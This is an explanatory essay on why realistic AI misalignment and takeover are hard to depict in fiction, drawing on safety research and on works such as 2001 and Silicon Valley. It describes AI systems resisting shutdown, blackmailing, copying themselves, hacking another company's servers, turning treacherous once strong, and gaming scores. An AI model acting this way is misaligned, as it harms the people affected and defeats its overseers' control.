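# Why realistic AI misalignment is hard to dramatize on screen and in novels

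## What misalignment is and what a plot usually needs

In AI safety research, misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. The gravest outcome researchers discuss is a takeover, in which AI systems irreversibly gain control over humanity's future. Stories about machines taking over are at least as old as the word "robot", which comes from a Czech play of 1920, and they usually involve a long war against machines with human motives. In the account many researchers give, the AI harms people as a by-product of pursuing something else, and its takeover attempt succeeds or fails quickly. A film or novel based on that account therefore lacks an antagonist with human motives and a long conflict, both of which plots usually rely on.

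### How a machine ends up with the wrong goal

Some harms that AI systems cause are mistakes rather than misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, gives the example of an AI system that tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. This is a mistake because nobody had told the system about the funeral. A harm counts as misalignment if its cause lies in the system or its training, as when an assistant praises a bad argument because raters rewarded it for agreeing with them.

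One cause of misalignment is a misspecified objective, a goal or score that leaves out or distorts what people wanted. If a call centre manager pays staff by the number of calls they finish per hour, the manager will get many short calls, and some callers will hang up with their problem unsolved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, describes the same problem in AI systems that researchers trained on people's feedback about their answers. The systems got better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was right, but no better at giving right answers.

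A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the scoring is flawless and it was trained on acceptable behaviour. This is called goal misgeneralization, and the wrong goal shows only in new situations. Suppose an owner gives a dog treats only when it comes when called, and always wears the same treat pouch. The dog may have learned to come when called or to run to the pouch, and the owner can't tell which until a stranger puts the pouch on.

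Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization* with a software agent in a simulated 3D world. The agent earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a second bot always walked the right route, so the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that walked a wrong route, the agent followed that one too. It steered skilfully round the obstacles while its score fell further below zero, even though it had its past score as an input. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck is an ordinary breakdown that does little harm, but skilled pursuit of the wrong goal can do a great deal of damage. Researchers fear this second kind of failure, which the stock image of a computer going haywire leaves out.

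A system can have both faults at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. Flawed scores are already very common, but it is less clear how often either fault would produce a system capable of a takeover. That would require a long-term goal, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rates the chance that misgeneralization produces a harmful one anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

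### Why a wrong goal could lead to a conflict

A machine that cared too much about coffee would be only a nuisance if it didn't also pursue instrumental goals, which are things useful for almost any final goal, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) explains that a sufficiently intelligent machine on its way to get coffee will work out that it fails if someone switches it off first, so disabling the off switch becomes part of the task. The machine doesn't need to fear death to reach this conclusion. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), a chess program with no purpose except winning would have the same reason to stay on until the end of the game.

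*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that human beings consist of useful resources, "such as conveniently located atoms", and depend on many more. An AI system that took all of these for its own project could drive humanity extinct without any hostility toward people.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects to the argument's step from "useful for many goals" to "likely to be pursued". An agent may have several goals, and something that serves one can hinder others. Robbing a bank could pay for a keen traveller's trips, but most keen travellers don't rob banks. So we can't conclude that a system will resist shutdown without knowing what else it values and how strongly.

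Experiments provide some evidence for this worry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists attempted self-preservation, blackmail and systems' attempts to copy themselves outside their developers' control among the behaviours researchers have observed in controlled tests. These behaviours appeared under specific circumstances, so the tests don't show how common they would be elsewhere.

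Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, revisits a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question covered any route to that outcome, including people misusing AI, so these are not estimates of takeover alone. Writers don't need to settle the number, because a takeover is about as hard to depict honestly whether they think its probability is 2% or 50%.

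### What a conventional plot is made of

The film scholar Bordwell (2007), in *Anatomy of the Action Picture*, describes Hollywood's storytelling habits as norms, meaning preferred options within a tradition, and filmmakers do depart from them. The most basic norm is that the protagonist and the antagonist both want something, and their efforts to get it drive the story. Scenes introduce causes whose effects come later. Deadlines keep up the pressure, and one is close to compulsory at the climax.

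Screenwriters usually arrange this material in three acts, a scheme that the screenwriting teacher Syd Field made popular. As Cutting and Armstrong (2019) summarize it in *Large-scale narrative events in popular cinema*, the first act takes up the first quarter of the film. It introduces the characters and raises a dramatic question, typically whether the hero will outwit the opponent. The second act fills the middle half, as the two struggle and the stakes rise. The third act answers the question. Bordwell and Kristin Thompson split the middle into complications, which sharpen or change the hero's goals, and development, which holds off the climax with delays and reversals.

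Viewers seem to notice these big units. Cutting and Armstrong showed seven films to students who had never taken a film course and asked them to divide each into parts. The students' divisions correlated with those of film theory at 0.42 to 0.89, depending on the film. *Narrative theory and the dynamics of popular movies* found that the images also follow this structure. The picture gets darker towards the hero's lowest point, and in the climax shots get much shorter and movement peaks.

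Bordwell's worked example is the spy thriller *Mission: Impossible III*. Its villain, an arms dealer, is responsible for the death of an agent the hero trained, then kidnaps the hero's wife and gives him 48 hours to hand over a device called the Rabbit's Foot. At the climax the hero has about four minutes to live, and he uses them to kill the villain. One character calls the Rabbit's Foot "real end-of-the-world stuff", but the film never reveals what it is. The plot works without the audience understanding the danger, but it needs a villain who wants the device.

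A conventional thriller relies on an opponent with a motive, a hero whose choices matter, a second act of rising conflict and a climax that resolves it. Misalignment makes each of these harder to write.

### Where the two fail to fit

| Mismatch | Conventional plot | Misalignment as researchers describe it | Where the mismatch comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hatred | An opponent with a motive | A system that harms people as a side effect | The nature of the risk |
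| No fair fight | A hero whose choices could win | A system far more capable than its opponents | A contested assumption about ability |
| Too fast or too diffuse | A long middle of rising conflict | A takeover that is over quickly, or a drift with no decisive event | Contested assumptions about takeoff and about the route |
| No second try | Setbacks, then a climax the hero can win | A loss that nobody can reverse | Finality from the nature of the risk; lack of warning from a contested assumption |

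An indifferent optimizer, a machine that harms people as a side effect of pursuing its goal, has no grudge for a hero to discover or appease. A human villain who used AI as a weapon would supply a motive, but researchers class that as misuse, which is a different risk from misalignment. A misaligned system can still sound hateful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an early chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Its developers had not intended this, and a system can produce such threats without malice.

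A takeover is also, by definition, something humans can't undo. "Loss of control" is a broader term, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses both when regaining control is impossible and when it is only "extremely costly". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on that distinction. It adds that a permanent loss need not mean extinction, since people might survive on the margins of a world they no longer run.

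Shah and colleagues give a small example of the difference. They rewarded a program for chopping trees, and it learned to chop well before it learned to hold back, so it usually cut down the whole forest. The trees grew back very slowly, and the program eventually learned to leave enough of them standing. In another version, the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero. The program cut down every tree, and the forest could not recover, whatever the program learned later.

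Researchers disagree about whether the first serious failure would also be the last. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general abilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort, which would let developers find their errors on weaker systems first. Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in a test at OpenAI reached the internet and spent days hacking into another company's servers. But developers would learn less from such failures if a system behaved well while weak and acted on its own goals only once it expected to succeed. Safety writers call this a treacherous turn.

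How unfair a fight between humans and a misaligned AI would be depends on how far the AI's abilities exceed ours. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* finds no principled reason why AI should stop improving at the level of the most capable humans. Sceptics cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argue that AI will never acquire the abilities a takeover requires, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A story can have a real contest if its AI falls between these positions and is dangerous but beatable.

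Speed is the most uncertain of the four. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the case for a short one rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the research better. In a simple economic model, whether this loop accelerates depends on the returns to research, written *r*. If *r* is above 1, each improvement in the software leads to a proportionally larger one, and progress speeds up even on a fixed stock of computers. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites estimates by Erdil and colleagues of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, and of somewhat more than 1 in several other fields, where the data are too thin to rule out a value below 1. The model also overestimates speed because it ignores the computing power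 that experiments use. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 20% to explosive growth within two years of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Even if progress is smooth relative to research effort, AI could multiply that effort so much that abilities leap from one month to the next, so smooth progress helps a storyteller less than it seems to.

Humans could also lose control of AI without a coup. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that "loss of control" usually refers to takeover by capable, misaligned AI, although there are many other ways to lose control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes one such account, *Gradual Disempowerment* by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. In that account, no single system has to plot anything, because the risk comes from "complex interactions between multiple societal systems"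 that each slip away from human influence.

Many possible scenarios fall between too fast and too diffuse to dramatize. For example, a takeoff could last a year or two, with AI systems strong enough to be dangerous but weak enough to be defeated. This would give a writer a full second act, and the evidence doesn't rule it out. But a scenario isn't more likely because it would film well, and Bostrom calls the tendency to think otherwise "good-story bias".

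## Why a good story makes a poor forecast

Much of what people hear about the future comes from films, television and novels. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) suggests that if this material shapes our sense of what is plausible, we will overrate the probability of futures that make good stories, because they will feel familiar and real.

Bostrom's example is a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilization replacing it. Hardly anyone has seen such a film, because it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". Yet this ending may be much more probable than one in which human heroes fight off an army of robots. Bostrom names two exceptions to fiction's preference for happy endings, the film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, but neither has a sudden extinction. Much of *Dr. Strangelove* follows attempts to call back the bombers,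 and Shute's characters wait months for the fallout to reach Australia.

Bostrom advises believing a little more in boring hypotheses and a little less in dramatic ones. He expects this to give more weight to the risks that are hardest to make into an appealing story, and possibly to raise the estimated probability of existential disaster overall.

He doesn't say how large the correction should be, and he calls the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. The correction also applies to outcomes other than extinction. A century in which AI turns out to be about as dangerous as electricity would make a dull film too, so by the same reasoning we should raise our estimate of its probability. The bias is a reason to distrust the feeling that a future is plausible because we have seen something like it on screen, but it isn't evidence for any particular unfilmed future.

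### Treating a film as a historical case

When Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, brought up advanced AI, people often asked if he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he explains why it is a mistake to start from these films, even if nobody believes them.

He begins with Bostrom's point that storytellers and forecasters have different jobs. But he thinks correcting for known distortions, such as the happy ending, wouldn't be enough, because a story can't express its author's uncertainty, even though its characters can be ignorant. In his parody of a story that tries to, the hero carries a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

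Forecasters can assign probabilities to several timelines. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates how long it will take to get from human-level AI to AI that could produce a century of technological progress in one year. He gives a 25% chance that it takes less than two years, 50% that it takes less than ten and 75% that it takes less than fifty. A screenwriter has to pick one number, which determines the film's genre, such as a thriller for two years or a family saga for fifty.

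Yudkowsky next argues that we need most of our evidence just to find an idea worth considering. He calls the plot of *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to single out one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones. The first 98 bits narrow these to four candidates, and only two more are needed to choose among them. Someone who asks "will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" has skipped that narrowing and let a scriptwriter choose the candidate.

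The film also brings to mind robot armies and a long struggle, so people ask who will win. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much the outcome depends on how developers build the first AIs.

Yudkowsky observes that people treat films as evidence even though they don't take them for prophecy. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But when he says "suppose we build a very smart AI", people reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet much like Earth. He once made the same mistake. Someone argued that brain-computer interfaces wouldn't add much intelligence, because a character with advanced ones in a Vernor Vinge novel wasn't very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was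 arguing about a person who had never existed. The novel was evidence only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to his forecast.

The essay relies on Yudkowsky's own conversations, so we can't tell from it how common the mistake is. We would need experiments to learn what audiences absorb from fiction.

### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed experimentally in 1983 that people can rate a forecast as more probable when an added detail supplies a cause. This is an example of the conjunction fallacy, which is rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone. "A and B" can't be more probable, because every future in which both happen is also a future in which A happens.

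In April 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the probability of various events in 1983. Half of the students estimated the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. The earthquake is only one of many possible causes of such a flood, yet the students who read about it gave higher estimates.

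That July they ran a similar test on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group judged the chance that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

| Outcome | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate with a cause added |
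|---|---|---|
| A flood drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | 3.1%, with an earthquake in California |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | 0.47%, with an invasion of Poland |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |

These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high guesses. On average, the forecasters rated the longer story about Poland more than three times as likely as the outcome it included.

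Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. For example, a diplomatic break would be quite likely if Russia invaded Poland. People start from that high figure and don't lower it enough to account for how unlikely the invasion is.

Motives work the same way. In another experiment, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a meek, secretive importer called Mr. P. by likelihood. Of those who read that he had killed one of his employees, 23% ranked this above his being a drug addict. When the statement said he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. Mr. P. could have killed for many other reasons, so the version with the motive is less probable. The students weren't judging a machine, but the result suggests why a film's AI seems more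 believable with a grudge. The grudge makes its attack easier to imagine, even though "the AI attacks out of resentment" is a narrower claim than "the AI attacks".

Some of the errors could come from misreading. A person who sees both statements might take "they suspend relations" to mean "they suspend relations without an invasion". Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* (2007) that this can't explain the forecasters' answers, because each group saw only one statement. In 2021, Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues published a replication with 1,032 people that used two of the classic personality sketches. The results for the better-known sketch, about a woman named Linda, supported Tversky and Kahneman. But personality sketches aren't forecasts, so this is only indirect support for the results on Poland and the flood.

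The wording of the question also matters. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible. When the researchers asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the error. Counting cases helps people see that one group is part of the other, but a film shows them a single case.

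### One plot and the many routes to its ending

Suppose a novelist plots an AI takeover in ten steps. The system learns the wrong goal, hides it from its developers, copies itself out of the laboratory, earns money and so on. If each step has an 80% chance of happening, whether or not the others happen, the probability of the whole plot is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%. An eleventh step at 80% might make the novel more convincing, but it would lower the probability to about 9%.

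Suppose there are thirty independent routes to a takeover, each with a 5% probability. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.215, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 79%. A reader could correctly reject each of the thirty stories as unlikely and still be wrong to feel safe. Likewise, the owner of an old car may expect a breakdown this year without knowing which part will fail.

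Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios will overrate the ones that are easy to picture. A plan that succeeds through a string of likely steps is easier to picture than a failure that could come about in many ways, each unlikely, even when the two are equally probable.

These numbers are made up, and the low result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. In the ten-step plot, the right figure for each step is its probability given that all the earlier steps have happened. An AI system that has already fooled its developers can probably fool a bank. If the first step has a probability of 80% and each later one has a probability of 95% given the steps before it, the whole plot has a probability of about 50% instead of 11%.

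Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) takes an example from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four stages. At 50% each, the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets gave him 74%. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, from the complex systems institute NECSI, also objects that Silver treated the stages as independent. According to Business Insider, Silver later admitted that "we basically got the Republican race wrong". Trump's win alone doesn't refute the forecast, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence against it, and suggests that Silver's estimates for the later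 stages didn't allow for what surviving the earlier ones would reveal.

Yudkowsky adds that people leave out alternative routes and avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. He criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of this kind, which concerned whether frozen bodies could one day be revived. Kaufman replied that his figures already took the earlier stages into account, and that he had left out other routes because one was much more likely than the rest. If he was right about both, multiplying the probabilities was a sound method.

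Nearly all thirty routes need an AI system that can overcome organized human resistance. Say there is a 20% chance that such a system ever exists, and that if it does, each route has a 25% chance of success. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 20%, not 79%, because the routes tend to fail together.

Small errors in the estimate for each route also add up. If each independent route has a 1% chance rather than 5%, the combined probability drops from 79% to 26%, and hardly anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk by intuition. TFD observes in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that people who argue from many routes rarely write the numbers down. They just call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough, and the overestimate goes unnoticed.

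### Do forecasts of doom follow Hollywood plots?

People who predict an AI catastrophe tell stories too, and a critic can use the bias argument against them. Timothy B. Lee's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI, 2024) makes this argument using *The Imitation Game*, a film about the wartime codebreaker Alan Turing. In the film, Turing realizes in a bar that German messages repeat certain phrases, races back to his machine and breaks the code in under three minutes. Cryptographers of the time already knew this technique. The film also gives him a team of about six, whereas thousands worked at Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre.

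Lee finds the same sudden leap in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI system might redesign itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, perhaps within "minutes, hours, or days". He objects that AI systems were already helping to build their successors without such a leap. Meta had used its Llama models to write or filter training data for Llama 3.1 in more than 30 ways, yet the number of people credited on the project had grown from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736.

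In Lee's reading, the lone genius becomes a single AI system that outwits the world like a comic-book villain. Real companies run many copies of a model for many customers, so people threatened by one copy could ask another for help. He compares this to chess, where a human loses to the best program but can compete evenly with it if a copy is helping her.

One reply is that the danger doesn't depend on these plot devices. Lee himself cites two writers, Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, who describe people gradually losing control of billions of AI systems, with no sudden leap and no single villain. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, defends the idea of AI quickly overtaking humans on similar grounds. AI could have several advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of them might be enough.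 TFD's warning applies to that list, but removing one of thirty independent 5% routes lowers the total probability only from 79% to 77%. To lower it much further, a critic needs an objection that affects most of the routes at once.

Lee expects people to keep AI systems under close control because people will want to make the important decisions themselves. In the comments below the article, readers of Understanding AI replied that competition will prevent this, because a company or army that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. Lee responded that strategic decisions rarely need to be fast and often involve a choice between values. This disagreement matters much more than the resemblance to films. The chess example doesn't settle it in Lee's favour, because the human in his fair fight plays whatever the program recommends. That protects her only if the program works toward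 her goals, and the alignment problem is how to ensure that it does.

Lee's later article, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025), relies much less on Hollywood. He now thinks it is complacent to dismiss superhuman AI as too distant to worry about. He considers the weakest step in the case for doom to be the one from high intelligence to power over the physical world, because even a brilliant system would have to wait for slow experiments and would start with far fewer resources than governments. This argument is stronger, and it does not depend on films about AI.

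Later events have undercut one of Lee's examples from 2024. He imagined a science chatbot that suggests hacking into someone else's data centre to finish an experiment sooner, and saw no reason why anyone would give it the power to do so. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had meant to give them that power. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) describes how the break-in changed the mind of its writer, an employee of an AI safety organization who had "scoffed" at the idea of an AI system deciding to escape during a laboratory test. The break-in doesn't confirm the rest of any takeover story, but it does show that events that sound like a film plot can happen.

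The bias argument is therefore weak evidence for both sides. Bostrom can use it to explain why people might neglect a sudden extinction, but not to show that one is likely. Lee can use it to ask whether a forecaster chose a step because it was probable or because it was exciting, but an exciting step may still be probable. The direction of the bias is also unclear. Bostrom worries that audiences prefer stories in which humanity wins, while *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that scary stories draw larger audiences than happy ones.

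A single vivid story can also mislead people about what to do. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) recommends considering several failures side by side, because a remedy for one can make another worse. Limiting powerful AI to governments and trusted companies might prevent some disasters, but it would also concentrate power, which is itself dangerous. People will probably favor the limits if they have seen only a film about an escaped AI, and oppose them if they have seen only one about a tyrant.

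## Choosing what goes wrong with the machine's goal

A story about misaligned AI needs a fault in the machine's goal, and the fault affects what audiences think would have prevented the disaster. If the machine misread an order, they will conclude that someone should have worded it better. If the machine learned a goal that nobody wrote down, it is much less obvious what anyone should have done.

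Most of the well-known stories use one or more of four overlapping faults. The machine takes an order too literally, receives conflicting orders, protects people more than they want, or pursues a badly chosen score.

### Taking an order literally

In a literal-genie story, the machine does exactly what someone told it, not what they meant. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI risk to newcomers, puts King Midas, some of the golems of Jewish legend and "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" in this group. The last is a poem Goethe wrote in 1797, which Disney adapted as a segment of *Fantasia* in 1940.

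In Disney's version, Mickey Mouse is the apprentice, who has to fetch water from the well. When the sorcerer leaves his magic hat behind, Mickey puts it on, brings a broom to life and teaches it to carry the water. Then he falls asleep. He wakes in a flood, can't make the broom stop, and chops it to pieces with an axe. Every splinter grows into a new broom with its own buckets. The sorcerer comes back and undoes the spell.

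The fault in the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" segment of *Fantasia* takes almost no explaining. Mickey told the broom to carry water but never told it when to stop, and viewers can see how far things have gone from the water level. The broom has no face and bears Mickey no ill will. His first attempt at a fix makes the flooding worse, which gives the segment a small second act.

The segment is less accurate about how a machine would resist being stopped. The brooms come back because the spell is strong, whereas a machine with instrumental goals would have foreseen the attack and hidden the axe while Mickey slept. The segment also has a more powerful sorcerer who returns and stops the brooms, but in a takeover nobody would be powerful enough to stop the machine.

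### Orders that conflict

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is the usual example of a machine with conflicting orders, but no one in the film says that conflicting orders caused its failure.

In the film, HAL reports that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, who reads their lips through the window. HAL then kills Poole during a spacewalk, cuts off life support to the crew members in hibernation and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship, saying the mission is too important for Bowman to jeopardize. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's modules. A recorded message then reveals the true purpose of the mission, which HAL had known but the two astronauts had not. Nobody in the film connects this secret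 with the murders.

In the novel he wrote alongside the film, Arthur C. Clarke attributes HAL's behavior to conflicting orders. HAL's general task is to relay information accurately, but it also has orders to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole. If the crew are dead, HAL has nobody left to lie to and can satisfy both orders. In the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer confirms this diagnosis and says the contradiction made HAL paranoid.

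Stanley Kubrick, who directed *2001*, considered putting the explanation on screen. Rojas (2026), in *Forget Skynet*, quotes an early screenplay in which Mission Control concludes that HAL's "truth programming and the instructions to lie" had come into conflict. Leaving this out made HAL more frightening and the fault harder to identify. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) reads the same events as too much obedience, with HAL following the logic of the mission to the point of killing the crew. Self-protection could explain the killings, which begin only after HAL learns that the astronauts may disconnect it, but not the earlier false report about the antenna. The conflict between truth and lying explains that report better, although a simple malfunction would too.

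Even in Clarke's version, the conflicting orders explain why HAL looks for a way out, but not why it accepts murder as one. In the earliest draft, the computer is a robot called Socrates. When its designer asks it to turn off the oxygen of two hibernating men, it refuses, citing Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. HAL does roughly what Socrates refused to do. A writer who uses conflicting orders therefore also has to decide what is missing from the machine's goals.

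In Asimov's story "Liar!", which AISafety.info describes, a robot will hurt a woman whether it tells her the truth or keeps it from her. The First Law forbids both but gives no rule for choosing between them, and the story needs no other flaw in the robot's goal.

Conflicting orders also give the story a guilty human, the person who gave the second order. The choice of culprit evidently mattered in the sequels. In the novel *2010*, the order to keep the secret comes from Heywood Floyd, a main character, while in the 1984 film he is innocent and the White House is to blame.

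### Protecting people too much

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about robots whose goal sounds entirely good. Underhill sells simple household robots in a small town. He finds a rival shop full of sleek black "humanoids", which offer their services for free and follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They soon replace the police and the bank tellers and put Underhill out of business.

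The humanoids watch everything people do and forbid anything that might injure them. They operate on the brains of people who resist, to make them happy. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids and has been running from them. The two men try to destroy the humanoids' home planet with a beam and fail. After the humanoids operate on Sledge, he remembers nothing of his former life and says he is happy. The humanoids drive Underhill home, and he sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

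Williamson's plot depends on conflicts among the directive's three commands. When Underhill wants to do something risky, the humanoids can obey him or guard him, and they always guard him. Sledge worded the directive more carefully than Mickey worded his. But a war had destroyed Sledge's planet, and he wanted people to be safe, so he left out everything else that people want.

Williamson later traced the feeling of the story to his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib for too long. He remembered being overprotected by people "whom I couldn't hate because I loved them". Overprotection is a useful fault for a writer to give a machine, because most people have experienced it and will recognize it without an explanation of AI.

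The film *I, Robot* (2004) gives the same fault to a central computer called VIKI. Its robots obey Asimov's Three Laws, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. The fault comes mainly from the inaction clause, which requires a robot to step in when people are in danger. VIKI calculates that humanity will destroy itself if left alone, so it has robots impose a curfew and lets them use force against people who fight back.

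VIKI also replaces "a human being" with "humanity", which allows it to sacrifice some people for the sake of the rest. In Asimov's earlier story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world economy generalize the First Law in the same way. The film prepares viewers early on by showing a robot make the calculation between two people that VIKI later makes for everyone. The hero, the detective Del Spooner, hates robots because one pulled him out of a car crash and left a twelve-year-old girl to drown after calculating that he was more likely to survive.

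VIKI can defend its plan, so the film can stage a confrontation between opponents with reasons without inventing a grudge. But the scene turns the fault into a debate about freedom and safety, in which a viewer might even take VIKI's side. The film also puts the whole fault in VIKI, so every robot goes back to normal as soon as Spooner destroys it. Williamson's humanoids, by contrast, all share the directive, and his heroes fail when they try to strike at its source.

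### Pursuing a badly chosen score

*Silicon Valley*, an HBO comedy about a start-up called Pied Piper, ended in 2019 with a plot about Son of Anton, an AI system belonging to Gilfoyle, one of the company's engineers. In the first episode of the last season, his colleague Dinesh gets his own chatbot. According to The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley's final season puts Pied Piper at the top*, the two bots' conversation crashes the company network.

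In the sixth episode, Gilfoyle tells Son of Anton to find cheap hamburgers for the office lunch, and 4,000 pounds of raw beef patties arrive. He has also told it to remove the bugs from some software, and it has deleted the software. Morrow recounts in *AI can get you hamburgers, thousands of them if you’re not careful* that Gilfoyle suggests deleting everything may have been the most efficient way to get rid of the bugs, which is "technically and statistically correct". The hamburger order is a joke about a genie that takes wishes too literally, while the deletion is a joke about optimizing a score, since a program with no code has no bugs.

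Richard, the founder, bans the AI from company work. But when Pied Piper's new network starts to fail in front of a festival crowd, he gives a modified version of the AI complete access to the network. Drones dive at the audience and the power goes out. When the power returns, the network is running at 160% of its capacity and rising, as The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley takes a late series gamble* (2019) describes, and the company is saved.

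In the finale, Richard's colleague Monica gives him a framed copy of a text message he sent her. He had typed four full stops, but the copy shows three. The network has compressed his message, which was encrypted and should have been unreadable to it. The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley goes big and goes home* (2019) explains that the system has therefore found a way past basic encryption and will keep learning until it can break all encryption. Morrow, in *‘Silicon Valley’ cracks its last jokes*, lists banks, power grids and nuclear weapons among the things at risk.

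This fault is the most accurate so far. Well-encrypted data looks random, and random data can't be compressed, so a system that aims to compress everything has a reason to break the encryption, even though it isn't trying to spy on anyone. It works better than its makers had hoped by the measure they care about, so the failure looks like a success until someone counts the full stops.

The writers took their ending from something they heard about AI, not from a theory of misalignment. In *Powering Down*, an interview with Hunt (2019), the co-creator Mike Judge and the executive producer Alec Berg say they had planned for Richard to give his technology away. Then they heard about AI powerful enough to break encryption, and Judge thought, "Oh man, that's the ending." Technical consultants read scripts and watched rough cuts. Berg admits to some worry that the technical detail would put viewers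 off, but he compares the show to a medical drama, which people can follow without understanding the medicine, provided the jargon has some emotion attached. The full stops work this way because Richard finds out what is wrong with his greatest success while looking at a present that celebrates it.

A more ordinary example, invented along with its numbers, shows why a bad score can be so hard to resist. A hospital uses an AI system to run its emergency department and scores the system on average recorded waiting time, measured from when a clerk registers the patient to when a doctor begins treatment. At first, clerks register everyone at the door, and patients wait 120 minutes on average. The system can either rearrange the doctors' shifts so that they treat patients faster, or delay registration.

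| Policy | Average time from door to doctor | Part of it before registration | Recorded wait (the score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 120 minutes | 0 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Treat patients faster | 90 minutes | 0 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Register patients later | 140 minutes | 100 minutes | 40 minutes |

If *T* is the real wait and *d* is the delay before registration, the recorded wait is *T* − *d*. The system minimizes this number, so it picks late registration, which scores 40 rather than 90. Patients then wait 50 minutes longer than under the other policy. They also wait 20 minutes longer than before, because nurses can't sort patients by urgency until clerks have registered them. Patients who leave before registering aren't counted in the average.

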